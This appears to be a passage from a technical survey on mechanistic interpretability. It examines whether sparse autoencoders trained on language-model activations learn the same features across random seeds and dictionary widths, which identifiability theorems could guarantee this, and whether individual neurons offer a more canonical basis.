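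The other half of their work concerns networks with exactly as many activations as hidden variables. If the activations are non-negative and training also minimises their total energy at a fixed variance within each class, each neuron represents one variable, up to scale. This result assumes that the variables are exponentially distributed and have the same conditional entropy for every class. With too few activations for the task, the best encoder is generically nonlinear, and the hidden variables cannot be recovered even up to a linear map.

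Zhou and Klindt tested the sparse setting with 16 hidden variables and eight activations, with one to three randomly chosen variables active at a time. Sparse regression recovered the codes almost perfectly when it was given the learned $A$. Dictionary learning from the activations alone did worse. Its codes had a mean correlation of about $0.86$ with the true ones when one variable was active, and the correlation fell notably as more became active.

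When each sample has one active variable, the activations lie on 16 lines through the origin, one for each column of $A$. By Hillar and Sommer's theorem, two random samples on each line are enough to determine the dictionary, so a lack of uniqueness cannot explain the shortfall. The learning algorithm did not find the dictionary, even though the supports were random and the activations had no added noise.

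## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Researchers who don't know a network's true atoms can still train an SAE twice from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights) and compare the two dictionaries.

### Runs that differ only in the seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs with 32,768 atoms trained on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. All runs used the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. The SAEs were TopK, meaning the encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of each code and sets the rest to zero. To compare two runs, Paulo and Belrose computed the one-to-one matching of atoms with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the decoder vectors and once for the encoder vectors. An atom counted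 as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the atoms passed this test. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and about 131,000 atoms, 30% passed. With nine seeds, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Many unshared atoms were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in the other run had a cosine of 0.10 with it.

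In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported better agreement on the same model. They matched the decoder vectors of TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms and found an average absolute cosine of 0.80. The average was 0.51 for the rarest atoms and 0.96 for the most frequent.

The largest replication so far is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each atom reappeared in other runs. An atom counted as reappearing if another run had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, atoms reappeared in about 75% of runs. Roughly half of the atoms reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth in at most 5%.

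| Source | Activations | Autoencoder | Matching rule | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth feedforward block | TopK, 32,768 atoms | encoder and decoder cosine at least 0.7, same partner | 42% of atoms |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, a feedforward block | TopK, about 131,000 atoms | same | 30% of atoms |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | TopK, 16,384 atoms | average absolute decoder cosine | 0.80 |
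| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 12 | TopK, 4,096 atoms, 40 active | average absolute decoder cosine | 0.81 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | TopK, 16,384 atoms, 64 active | nearest decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 8 | ReLU, equal widths, 35 to 44 active | nearest decoder cosine above 0.7 | 94% of atoms |

### Why the figures differ

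The average cosine can be 0.80 even when far fewer than 80% of the atoms match. If half of the pairs had cosine 1 and half had cosine 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half of the atoms would pass a threshold of 0.7. That threshold is lenient, since two vectors with cosine 0.7 are 46 degrees apart and about half of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other. Such a match is still not a coincidence, because in 768 dimensions the nearest of 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.14.

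One-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same results when Paulo and Belrose compared them, and again when Gerasimov and colleagues did. Dictionary size and the number of active atoms matter more, and increasing either lowers agreement between TopK runs.

How often features reappear also depends on the SAE's architecture. ReLU SAEs set negative entries to zero and penalise the sum of the coefficients. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of the atoms of a ReLU SAE with 62 active atoms reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for a TopK SAE with 64. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance of the activations (83%, compared with 89%). Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable, which helps to explain the 94% in the table.

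Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK ahead of ReLU. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active atoms, which pulled the average down and probably account for much of the conflict. They also tuned each architecture's settings for the highest agreement between runs, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable value than to a typical one. A stability figure is hard to interpret without its matching rule and reconstruction error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds together with reconstruction loss.

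All of these figures compare atoms, but the codes can disagree even when the atoms match fairly well. For the TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues, the ratio of atoms active in both runs to atoms active in either was only 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 shared atoms out of the 40 active on an input.

### Dictionaries of different widths

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding an atom reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing information. If the error rises, the atom duplicates something the smaller SAE already represents and can replace the similar atoms there.

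An atom's largest cosine with any atom of the smaller SAE predicts fairly well which of these happens. The threshold was about 0.7 for GPT-2 and about 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,536 GPT-2 atoms, 657 (43%) had no counterpart above the threshold in a dictionary of 768, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%.

Larger dictionaries also combine atoms. Suppose the activations represent three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six atoms uses two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine atoms can have one for each combination. Both reconstruct the data exactly, but the larger one has sparser codes. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. It expressed each atom as a combination of about four of 2,304 new vectors. The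 vectors for the "Einstein" atom included ones for scientists, famous people and Germany.

This second SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The experiment shows that many atoms can be divided further, but the parts depend on the width of the second SAE and are no more canonical than the atoms.

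Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found another drawback of wider dictionaries. As SAE width increased, atoms responded less often, on average, to newly generated texts that resembled those on which they were active.

### When would two runs have to agree?

In symbols, the near-identifiability that Nelson and colleagues define means that two runs with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ satisfy, for some signed permutation matrix $\Pi$,

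$$\|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\| \le \epsilon_z \ \text{ for almost every } x, \qquad \|D - D'\Pi^T\| \le \epsilon_D .$$

The definition is informative only when $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small, because any two SAEs with bounded codes satisfy it for large enough values.

Their first theorem shows that the bound on the codes does not follow from the bound on the dictionary. For $k = 2$, the construction can use the four atoms

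$$(1,0), \quad (0,1), \quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1), \quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1,2).$$

The vector $(3,3)$ has two codes, $(3,3,0,0)$ and $(0,0,\sqrt5,\sqrt5)$. Any vector in the plane can be written using only the first two atoms or only the last two, so two encoders could share the dictionary, reconstruct equally well and never activate the same atom. The dictionary's spark is three, which is too low for codes with two active atoms to be unique. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs have them.

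The second theorem gives conditions under which both the atoms and the codes must nearly agree. The main condition is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property. The dictionary has the *approximate* restricted isometry property at level $\delta < 1$ if all eigenvalues of $D_S^T D_S$ lie between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$ for every set $S$ that occurs in the data as the union of the supports of two independent inputs, where $D_S$ contains only the atoms in $S$. The ordinary property requires this bound for all possible supports, not only those in the data.

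The theorem also needs two conditions on the codes:

- **Rich supports.** For every atom, two of the observed supports have only that atom in common. For every two atoms, there are disjoint observed supports that contain one each. A comma atom that is active only together with a punctuation atom violates the first part.
- **Diverse coefficients.** On each observed support, the codes spread over a region of positive volume.

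Nelson and colleagues strengthened the diversity condition after ICML accepted their paper, when they translated their proof into the proof checker Lean. The proof requires $k$ diverse samples that share a support in *both* SAEs, but the original condition guaranteed a shared support in only one SAE.

These samples make the span of the support's atoms in one SAE nearly equal to the span of some $k$ atoms in the other. If two supports share only atom $i$, the corresponding supports in the other SAE share exactly one atom, which must be close to atom $i$ up to sign. Suppose the samples' $k \times k$ matrix of codes has smallest singular value at least $\zeta$, and let $\alpha = \sqrt{1 - (2\delta/(1+\delta))^2}$. If both SAEs reconstruct almost every input to within

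$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt k\,(\alpha + 2)},$$

then matched atoms differ by at most

$$2\Big(1 + \frac2\alpha\Big)\,\frac{2\sqrt k\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}} ,$$

and a similar bound holds for the codes. Both bounds shrink to zero with $\epsilon$. The theorem also assumes sufficient training, in the sense that each code is the least-squares fit to its input among all codes with the same support.

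### Measured errors are far above the threshold

For inputs of unit length and $k = 40$, the permitted error is at most $0.0066$, even if the atoms are orthogonal and the codes are as diverse as possible. The TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues had a mean squared error of $0.166$ on Pythia-160M, which corresponds to an error of length $0.41$, about 60 times the permitted maximum. The GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues left 10% to 17% of the variance unexplained, so their errors are similar in size.

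The value of $\zeta$ that the proof guarantees makes the threshold far smaller, below $10^{-3{,}900}$. As in the theorem of Garfinkle and Hillar, rival codes may use any possible support, and there are about $3 \cdot 10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 of 4,096 atoms. Making dictionaries wider would not bring the error down to this threshold. The mean squared error of the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied fell only from 2.72 to 1.14 as the number of atoms grew from 768 to 98,304.

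The theorem therefore can't explain the agreement that researchers observe on real activations, but runs can agree even when the error exceeds the theorem's threshold. In one synthetic test by Nelson and colleagues, the error was about $0.03$, roughly five times the most favourable limit, and the runs agreed almost perfectly.

### A modified autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to the TopK SAE. First, they allowed negative coefficients, so a dictionary no longer needs separate atoms for opposite directions. Next, they added a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the approximate isometry property. The penalty takes the $2k$ atoms with the largest entries before the encoder discards any, and measures how far the eigenvalues of $D_S^T D_S$ are from one, where the columns of $D_S$ are those atoms. Finally, they replaced the encoder's single step with five, each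 of which corrects the previous code.

They tested each version on noiseless synthetic data built from 4,096 random atoms and on activations of Pythia-160M. In the table, "error" is the mean squared error, "atoms" is the average absolute cosine of matched atoms, and "codes" is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Version | Synthetic: error | atoms | codes | Pythia: error | atoms | codes |
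|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed coefficients | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| … and isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| … and five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the full method recovers nearly the same dictionary and codes every time. On Pythia-160M, no version improves both the error and the stability of the atoms. Signed coefficients give the most stable atoms and codes but a slightly higher error. The five-step encoder has the lowest error, but its atoms and supports agree slightly less than those of the ordinary TopK SAE. However, the average distance between matched codes falls from 49% to 30% of their length.

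On Pythia-160M, the penalty reduces the mean squared deviation of the eigenvalues, as intended, from $0.183$ to $0.114$, close to the value of about $0.10$ for 80 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions. But the theorem depends on the largest deviation, which this average does not control.

### Several optima or failed training?

Two runs can disagree because several dictionaries are equally good, or because training did not reach the best one. The synthetic data above have a dictionary that fits them exactly, so the failures there come from the encoder or the training. With signed coefficients, the learned dictionaries were already good, and the agreement between the codes rose from 0.49 to 0.91 when Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method that selects one atom at a time.

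Results from the ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues are direct evidence that standard SAE training can fail. The ordered SAE is also trained to reconstruct each input from only the first $\ell$ atoms, for many values of $\ell$, so the most useful atoms come first. On synthetic data with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions and five active at a time, it reached an error of $0.007$ and an average cosine of 0.81 with the true atoms, compared with $0.026$ and 0.48 for a standard TopK SAE. Both have the same architecture, so the standard SAE could have represented the better solution, but its training did not find it. On Gemma-2 2B, the ordered SAE gave a more consistent order and more stable early atoms, but its average stability was lower than that of the Matryoshka SAEs it extends, which use only a few values of $\ell$.

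In other cases, the data do not determine the answer. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive an optimal solution for a simplified SAE whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. In one example, two atoms point in opposite directions and have coefficients $1.0$ and $0.8$. The SAE returns $0.2$ and $0$, even though its atoms are correct. No encoder could do better, because both codes produce the same activation. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to coordinates that mix many features. This made the atoms more interpretable in their experiments, but it cannot separate identical inputs. They also prove that the optimum is unique and recovers the true features as the probability that a feature is active tends to zero. In that limit, inputs almost never contain two features at once, whereas the SAEs above use 40 or 64 atoms per input.

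Runs also learn different atoms when the SAE's dictionary is larger or smaller than the true one. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 atoms and trained SAEs with 160. Each run matched the true atoms well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77 because the data don't determine the surplus atoms. When SAEs with 80 atoms were trained on data from 800, the averages fell to 0.75 with the true atoms and 0.60 between runs.

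Song and colleagues use Hillar and Sommer's theorem to argue that TopK training leads to a unique dictionary when the sizes match. But the theorem requires about $2 \cdot 10^{200}$ samples for 16,384 atoms with 32 active, and they trained on 500 million tokens. They also assume that encoding $Ax$ returns $x$ for every $k$-sparse code $x$. A standard encoder with weight matrix $W$ cannot do this for an overcomplete dictionary if $k \ge 2$. When atoms $i$ and $j$ are both active, the $i$-th output must not depend on $x_j$, so $WA$ would have to be the identity. This is impossible because the rank of $WA$ is at most the dimension $n$ of the activations, which is smaller than the number of atoms.

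Gerasimov and colleagues built a case in which both causes may play a part. Each sample combines eight of 100 atoms in 32 dimensions, and 20 of the 100 lie in a common plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the learned atoms for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When two atoms of the plane are active together, many other pairs could replace them. But about a third of the samples contain exactly one of the 20, and these samples carry information about that atom's direction. The team partly recovered the true atoms by clustering inputs on which a single unstable atom was active, so standard training had not used all the information in the data.

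The unstable atoms of GPT-2 may have a similar origin. The space they span in one run also approximately contains the unstable atoms of other runs. But the effective dimension of this space is about 60% of that of the whole space, so the evidence is much weaker than for a plane. Unstable atoms are active less often than stable ones, and removing four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones still harms the reconstruction less. Their share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

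On a GPT-2 with random weights, few atoms were stable, so the method alone does not explain the agreement on the trained model. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the atoms of several runs, initialized new SAEs with those that reappeared most often, and trained them briefly. These dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and explained almost as much variance. At the error levels that SAEs currently reach, the reconstruction loss therefore differs little between dictionaries with noticeably different atoms.

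## Which guarantee does a claim of canonical features need?

A claim that SAE features are canonical can mean four different things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim about the features | What would support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The data determine them, within a stated model class | a uniqueness theorem for exact fits, or a robust one for approximate fits | agreement between runs |
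| Independent training runs recover them | robust uniqueness, and evidence that training reaches a good enough fit | uniqueness alone |
| Different widths and methods agree on them | a theorem that compares dictionaries of different sizes and objectives | a theorem for a fixed number of atoms |
| The network computes with them | experiments on the network | any theorem about the activations alone |

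Uniqueness does not guarantee that training finds the features. In Zhou and Klindt's test with one active variable, the data determined the dictionary, but the learning algorithm did not recover it.

Few theorems compare dictionaries of different sizes. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows extra atoms, but if more than one atom is active at a time, the larger dictionary must have fewer than twice as many atoms as the true one. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs differ in size by a factor of up to 128.

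The distribution of a layer's activations does not determine which features the network uses. Suppose the activations are $(x_1, x_2)$, with independent sparse coordinates, and the next layer uses only the sum $x_1 + x_2$. The distribution determines the atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but moving an activation along $(1,-1)$ does not change the output. Another network could have the same activations and use the two coordinates separately, so a researcher must examine the later layers to tell the two networks apart.

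In their survey, Shi and colleagues treat recovering a direction and showing that it drives behaviour as separate levels of evidence. They describe a toy experiment in which 22 learned atoms matched true features with a cosine above 0.90. An atom counted as inert if its code stayed at zero whenever its matching feature was present. Two of the 22 atoms were inert in a well-trained dictionary, and up to 17 were inert in a degraded one.

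### Generic uniqueness and trained networks

Generic uniqueness shows that the model class is not inherently ambiguous. If almost every dictionary had alternatives that fit the data equally well, as almost every matrix factorisation does, we would have little reason to expect canonical features from any network.

But a trained network has one particular set of atoms, and training may favour exceptional ones. Shi and colleagues describe toy networks whose features form opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons, in several cases in mutually perpendicular blocks. Two regular pentagons in perpendicular planes, for example, give ten atoms in four dimensions. Ten generic atoms in four dimensions have spark five, so codes with two active atoms are unique. The pentagons have spark three. If $a_2$ and $a_5$ are the neighbours of $a_1$, then

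$$a_2 + a_5 \approx 0.618\,a_1 ,$$

where $0.618$ stands for $2\cos 72^\circ$. Two different non-negative codes therefore give the same activation.

Training starts from random weights, and if this randomness carries through to the atoms, they avoid any fixed set of measure zero with probability one. They can still lie close to such a set, though. If each atom shifts by $0.01$ in a random direction, the two sides of the equation typically differ by only about $0.015$, far below the reconstruction error of real SAEs. An analyst could not tell the two codes apart, even though the generic theorem applies to the shifted atoms.

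The pentagons come from toy models, and their shapes depend on the training objective and the data. They show that training can favour special arrangements, but not that language models contain them. Generic uniqueness is therefore a useful first test of a model class, but weak evidence about any one network.

### What would perturb the atoms?

Smoothed guarantees cover special arrangements too, because they hold in a neighbourhood of every dictionary. But they assume that the noise is added after the adversary has chosen the factors. A neural network starts from random weights, and training can then pull the atoms back towards a special arrangement.

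Training also has later sources of noise, such as the random order of the examples. Anari and colleagues' theorem allows dependent noise, as long as no coordinate can be predicted from the others. To use it, someone would have to show that a trained network's atoms have this property, although the atoms are unknown.

Even then, perturbing the atoms would not change which of them are active together, so a child atom that never appears without its parent would remain ambiguous. The part of the activations that the sparse model misses is a further problem. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and coauthors fitted to SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. With $m$ atoms, the unexplained fraction of the variance is about

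$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317} .$$

This gives 22% for a million atoms. The limit of 18.6% for very wide dictionaries is an extrapolation, not a proven floor.

In the same work, a linear function of the activation plus a constant predicted part of this error, with an average $R^2$ per coordinate between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE, so the error is not pure noise. Smoothed tensor theorems allow structured and even adversarial errors, but only very small ones.

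A smoothed theorem could still help explain why a method succeeds on many networks, by showing that it fails only when the atoms are finely tuned. But it could not certify the features of one particular network, because that network may be one of the cases where the method fails.

### Checking one learned dictionary

An analyst can apply a robust bound to a learned dictionary without knowing the true one, or whether one exists. Suppose an SAE with dictionary $D$ and codes $z$ reproduces every activation to within $\varepsilon$, and a rival does too. The rival then reproduces the SAE's outputs $Dz$ to within $2\varepsilon$. These outputs are exact sparse combinations of the atoms in $D$, so we can treat $D$ as the true dictionary in Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem. If $D$ and its codes meet the theorem's conditions and $2\varepsilon$ is small enough, every such rival of the same size and sparsity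 has nearly the same atoms.

The main objection to robust bounds is that current SAEs are not accurate enough for them to apply. The TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues have an error of about $0.41$ on inputs of unit length, about 60 times the largest error their own theorem could allow. The constants in these theorems are probably loose, but better constants would not be enough at this level of error.

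Suppose two atoms are perpendicular, and two inputs of unit length are each tilted 24 degrees from their own atom towards the other. Reconstructing each input from its own atom gives an error of $\sin 24^\circ \approx 0.41$. But the inputs are 42 degrees apart, so a single atom halfway between them fits both with an error of $\sin 21^\circ \approx 0.36$. A bound on the error alone therefore cannot determine even whether there are one or two atoms.

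A stronger theorem would have to use the direction of the errors as well as their size. If the errors around an atom pointed in all directions equally often, averaging over many inputs would reveal the atom. The errors on Gemma are partly predictable, which suggests that errors in real activations are not spread so evenly.

Of the three kinds of guarantee, a robust bound for the learned dictionary best fits a claim about a particular network, because it concerns that network's own data. A failed check is inconclusive, since the features may still be unique when the theorem does not apply.

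### Optimal dictionaries without a sparse model

The guarantees above all assume that sparse combinations of atoms fit the data exactly or closely. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, drops this assumption and asks how the training objective alone constrains an optimal dictionary. The objective is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the codes. The atoms $w_j$ have unit length, the codes $z_j$ are non-negative, and each reconstruction includes a constant vector $b$.

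Let $\bar z_j$ be the code of atom $j$ minus its average over the data, with $\bar z_j^{(i)}$ its value on input $i$. At any local optimum, every atom $d$ satisfies

$$\big(-w_j \cdot w_d\big)_j \;\in\; \operatorname{conv}\left\{ \left(\frac{\bar z_j^{(i)}}{|\min_l \bar z_j^{(l)}|}\right)_{\!j} \;:\; z_d^{(i)} = 0 \right\}.$$

The right-hand side is the set of weighted averages of the normalised codes on the inputs where atom $d$ is inactive.

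Suppose one atom represents dogs and another represents labradors. Whenever the dog atom is inactive, the labrador atom is too, so both codes are at their minimum and both normalised values are $-1$. The set therefore contains only the point $(-1,-1)$, and the condition requires the two atoms to have cosine $1$, which would make them identical. So an optimal dictionary cannot contain separate atoms for dogs and labradors with these activity patterns, but it can contain one atom for labradors and another for all other dogs. The absence of such hierarchies from an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network lacks them.

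Dorrell tested the condition on 14 million pairs of atoms from a GPT-2 SAE and found no violations on the type of text used for training, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia, on code, and on activations from other layers. For example, one atom responded to French loan words in English text. The same atom was active on much of French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical atom was active. A dictionary that is optimal for one data set can therefore be suboptimal for another, even if the network is the same.

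The objective also favours different atoms at different widths. Suppose an input equals $b + 3w_1 + 4w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular. Its codes add up to seven, but a single atom pointing from $b$ to the input would need a code of only five. Given enough atoms, an optimal dictionary therefore has one atom for each ray from $b$ that contains data, except rays whose inputs all lie so close to $b$ that encoding them is not worth the penalty.

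As the penalty tends to zero, $b$ becomes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. This point is unique unless all the data lie on a line, so the optimal atoms are also unique, and independent runs that reached this optimum would learn the same atoms. But if no two activations lie on the same ray, the dictionary is just a list of the inputs' directions.

The same analysis explains pairs of opposite atoms. When the penalty is small, a single variable gets one atom if it is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, and two opposite atoms if it is active on more than half. Dorrell's results all concern the ideal objective, without the restrictions of a particular encoder. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

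Data that do not determine individual features may still determine groups of them. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study observations that are a smooth, invertible function of hidden variables. They prove that the hidden variables influencing both of two sets of observations can be separated from those influencing only one. They do not assume that the function is linear or that the hidden variables are independent. But invertibility rules out having more hidden variables than observed ones, so the theorem does not cover overcomplete dictionaries.

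### Stable features that are not canonical

Disagreement between runs is evidence against a claim of canonical features, but agreement does not establish the claim. A simple example is principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

Let $y = s_1a_1 + s_2a_2$ with $a_1 = (1,0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent sparse sources with mean zero and variance one. The covariance matrix is

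$$a_1a_1^T + a_2a_2^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $1.6$ and $0.4$. The principal components point along $(2,1)$ and $(1,-2)$. They do not depend on a random seed, and an error of size $0.01$ in the covariance matrix rotates them by at most about half a degree. Keeping more components would not change the earlier ones, so they even agree across widths. But the first component lies halfway between the atoms, 27 degrees from each. Principal components are canonical among perpendicular directions ranked by variance, which is the wrong class for these data.

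A network also need not use the directions along which its activations vary most. At one site in a network, Shi and colleagues replaced the activation's component along the highest-variance direction with values from other inputs, and found that the direction had no functional effect after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 atoms for this direction, whereas an SAE trained to preserve the network's output used only two.

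Evidence from a trained network also needs a baseline. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

### Neurons as the privileged basis

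Some researchers reject the search for a hidden dictionary and study the network's own neurons. In a transformer, these are the hidden units of the feedforward (MLP) blocks. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation, and the block's output is the sum of these products. The vectors form a dictionary and the activations are its codes. Both can be read directly from the network, so there is no reconstruction error and the analyst doesn't have to choose a width or random seed.

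The rotation problem does not arise for neurons. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the function they compute. For example, ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$.

In simple networks, the function alone can even determine the neurons. Consider $f(x) = \sum_i \sigma_i(v_i \cdot x)$ with smooth functions $\sigma_i$. Its third derivatives at $x$ form the tensor

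$$\sum_i \sigma_i'''(v_i \cdot x)\, v_i^{\otimes 3},$$

so the neurons' input directions $v_i$ are its factors, and the uniqueness theorems for tensors apply. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Liu that recovers these directions from noisy values of $f$ at chosen inputs, even when there are more directions than dimensions, under certain non-degeneracy conditions.

These arguments fix the neurons of one given network, but a second training of the network could produce different ones. They also leave open whether single neurons have understandable meanings. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most do. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had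 two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job.

The essay also describes how a small image model might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting in wide SAEs, except that here the network is wider, rather than the SAE used to analyze it.

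In November, Anthropic published related evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined the vectors that neurons add to a model's activations. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The vectors also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), an earlier paper by Anthropic researchers, takes the opposite view and describes neurons as polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on the context. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because a neuron can have different roles in different contexts without having them at the same time. Shone and Dunlap's own example is a neuron that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking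 program, and for the evangelist credited with the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes one token to two unrelated facts, so whether it has one role or two depends on how a role is defined.

Neurons can also give sparse descriptions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that they are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each token through a few specialised blocks called experts. They found that setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They conclude that most neurons have a single dominant role, although some are genuinely polysemantic.

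*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. A description that is sparse in this sense can still be far too long for a person to read.

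It is easier to argue that the network computes with its neurons, since they are part of the computation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that, in open-weight models, selected neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Critics doubt that readable neurons amount to an understanding of the network. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. One reason single neurons may not be enough is that Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons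 to make a model get a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represented related concepts.
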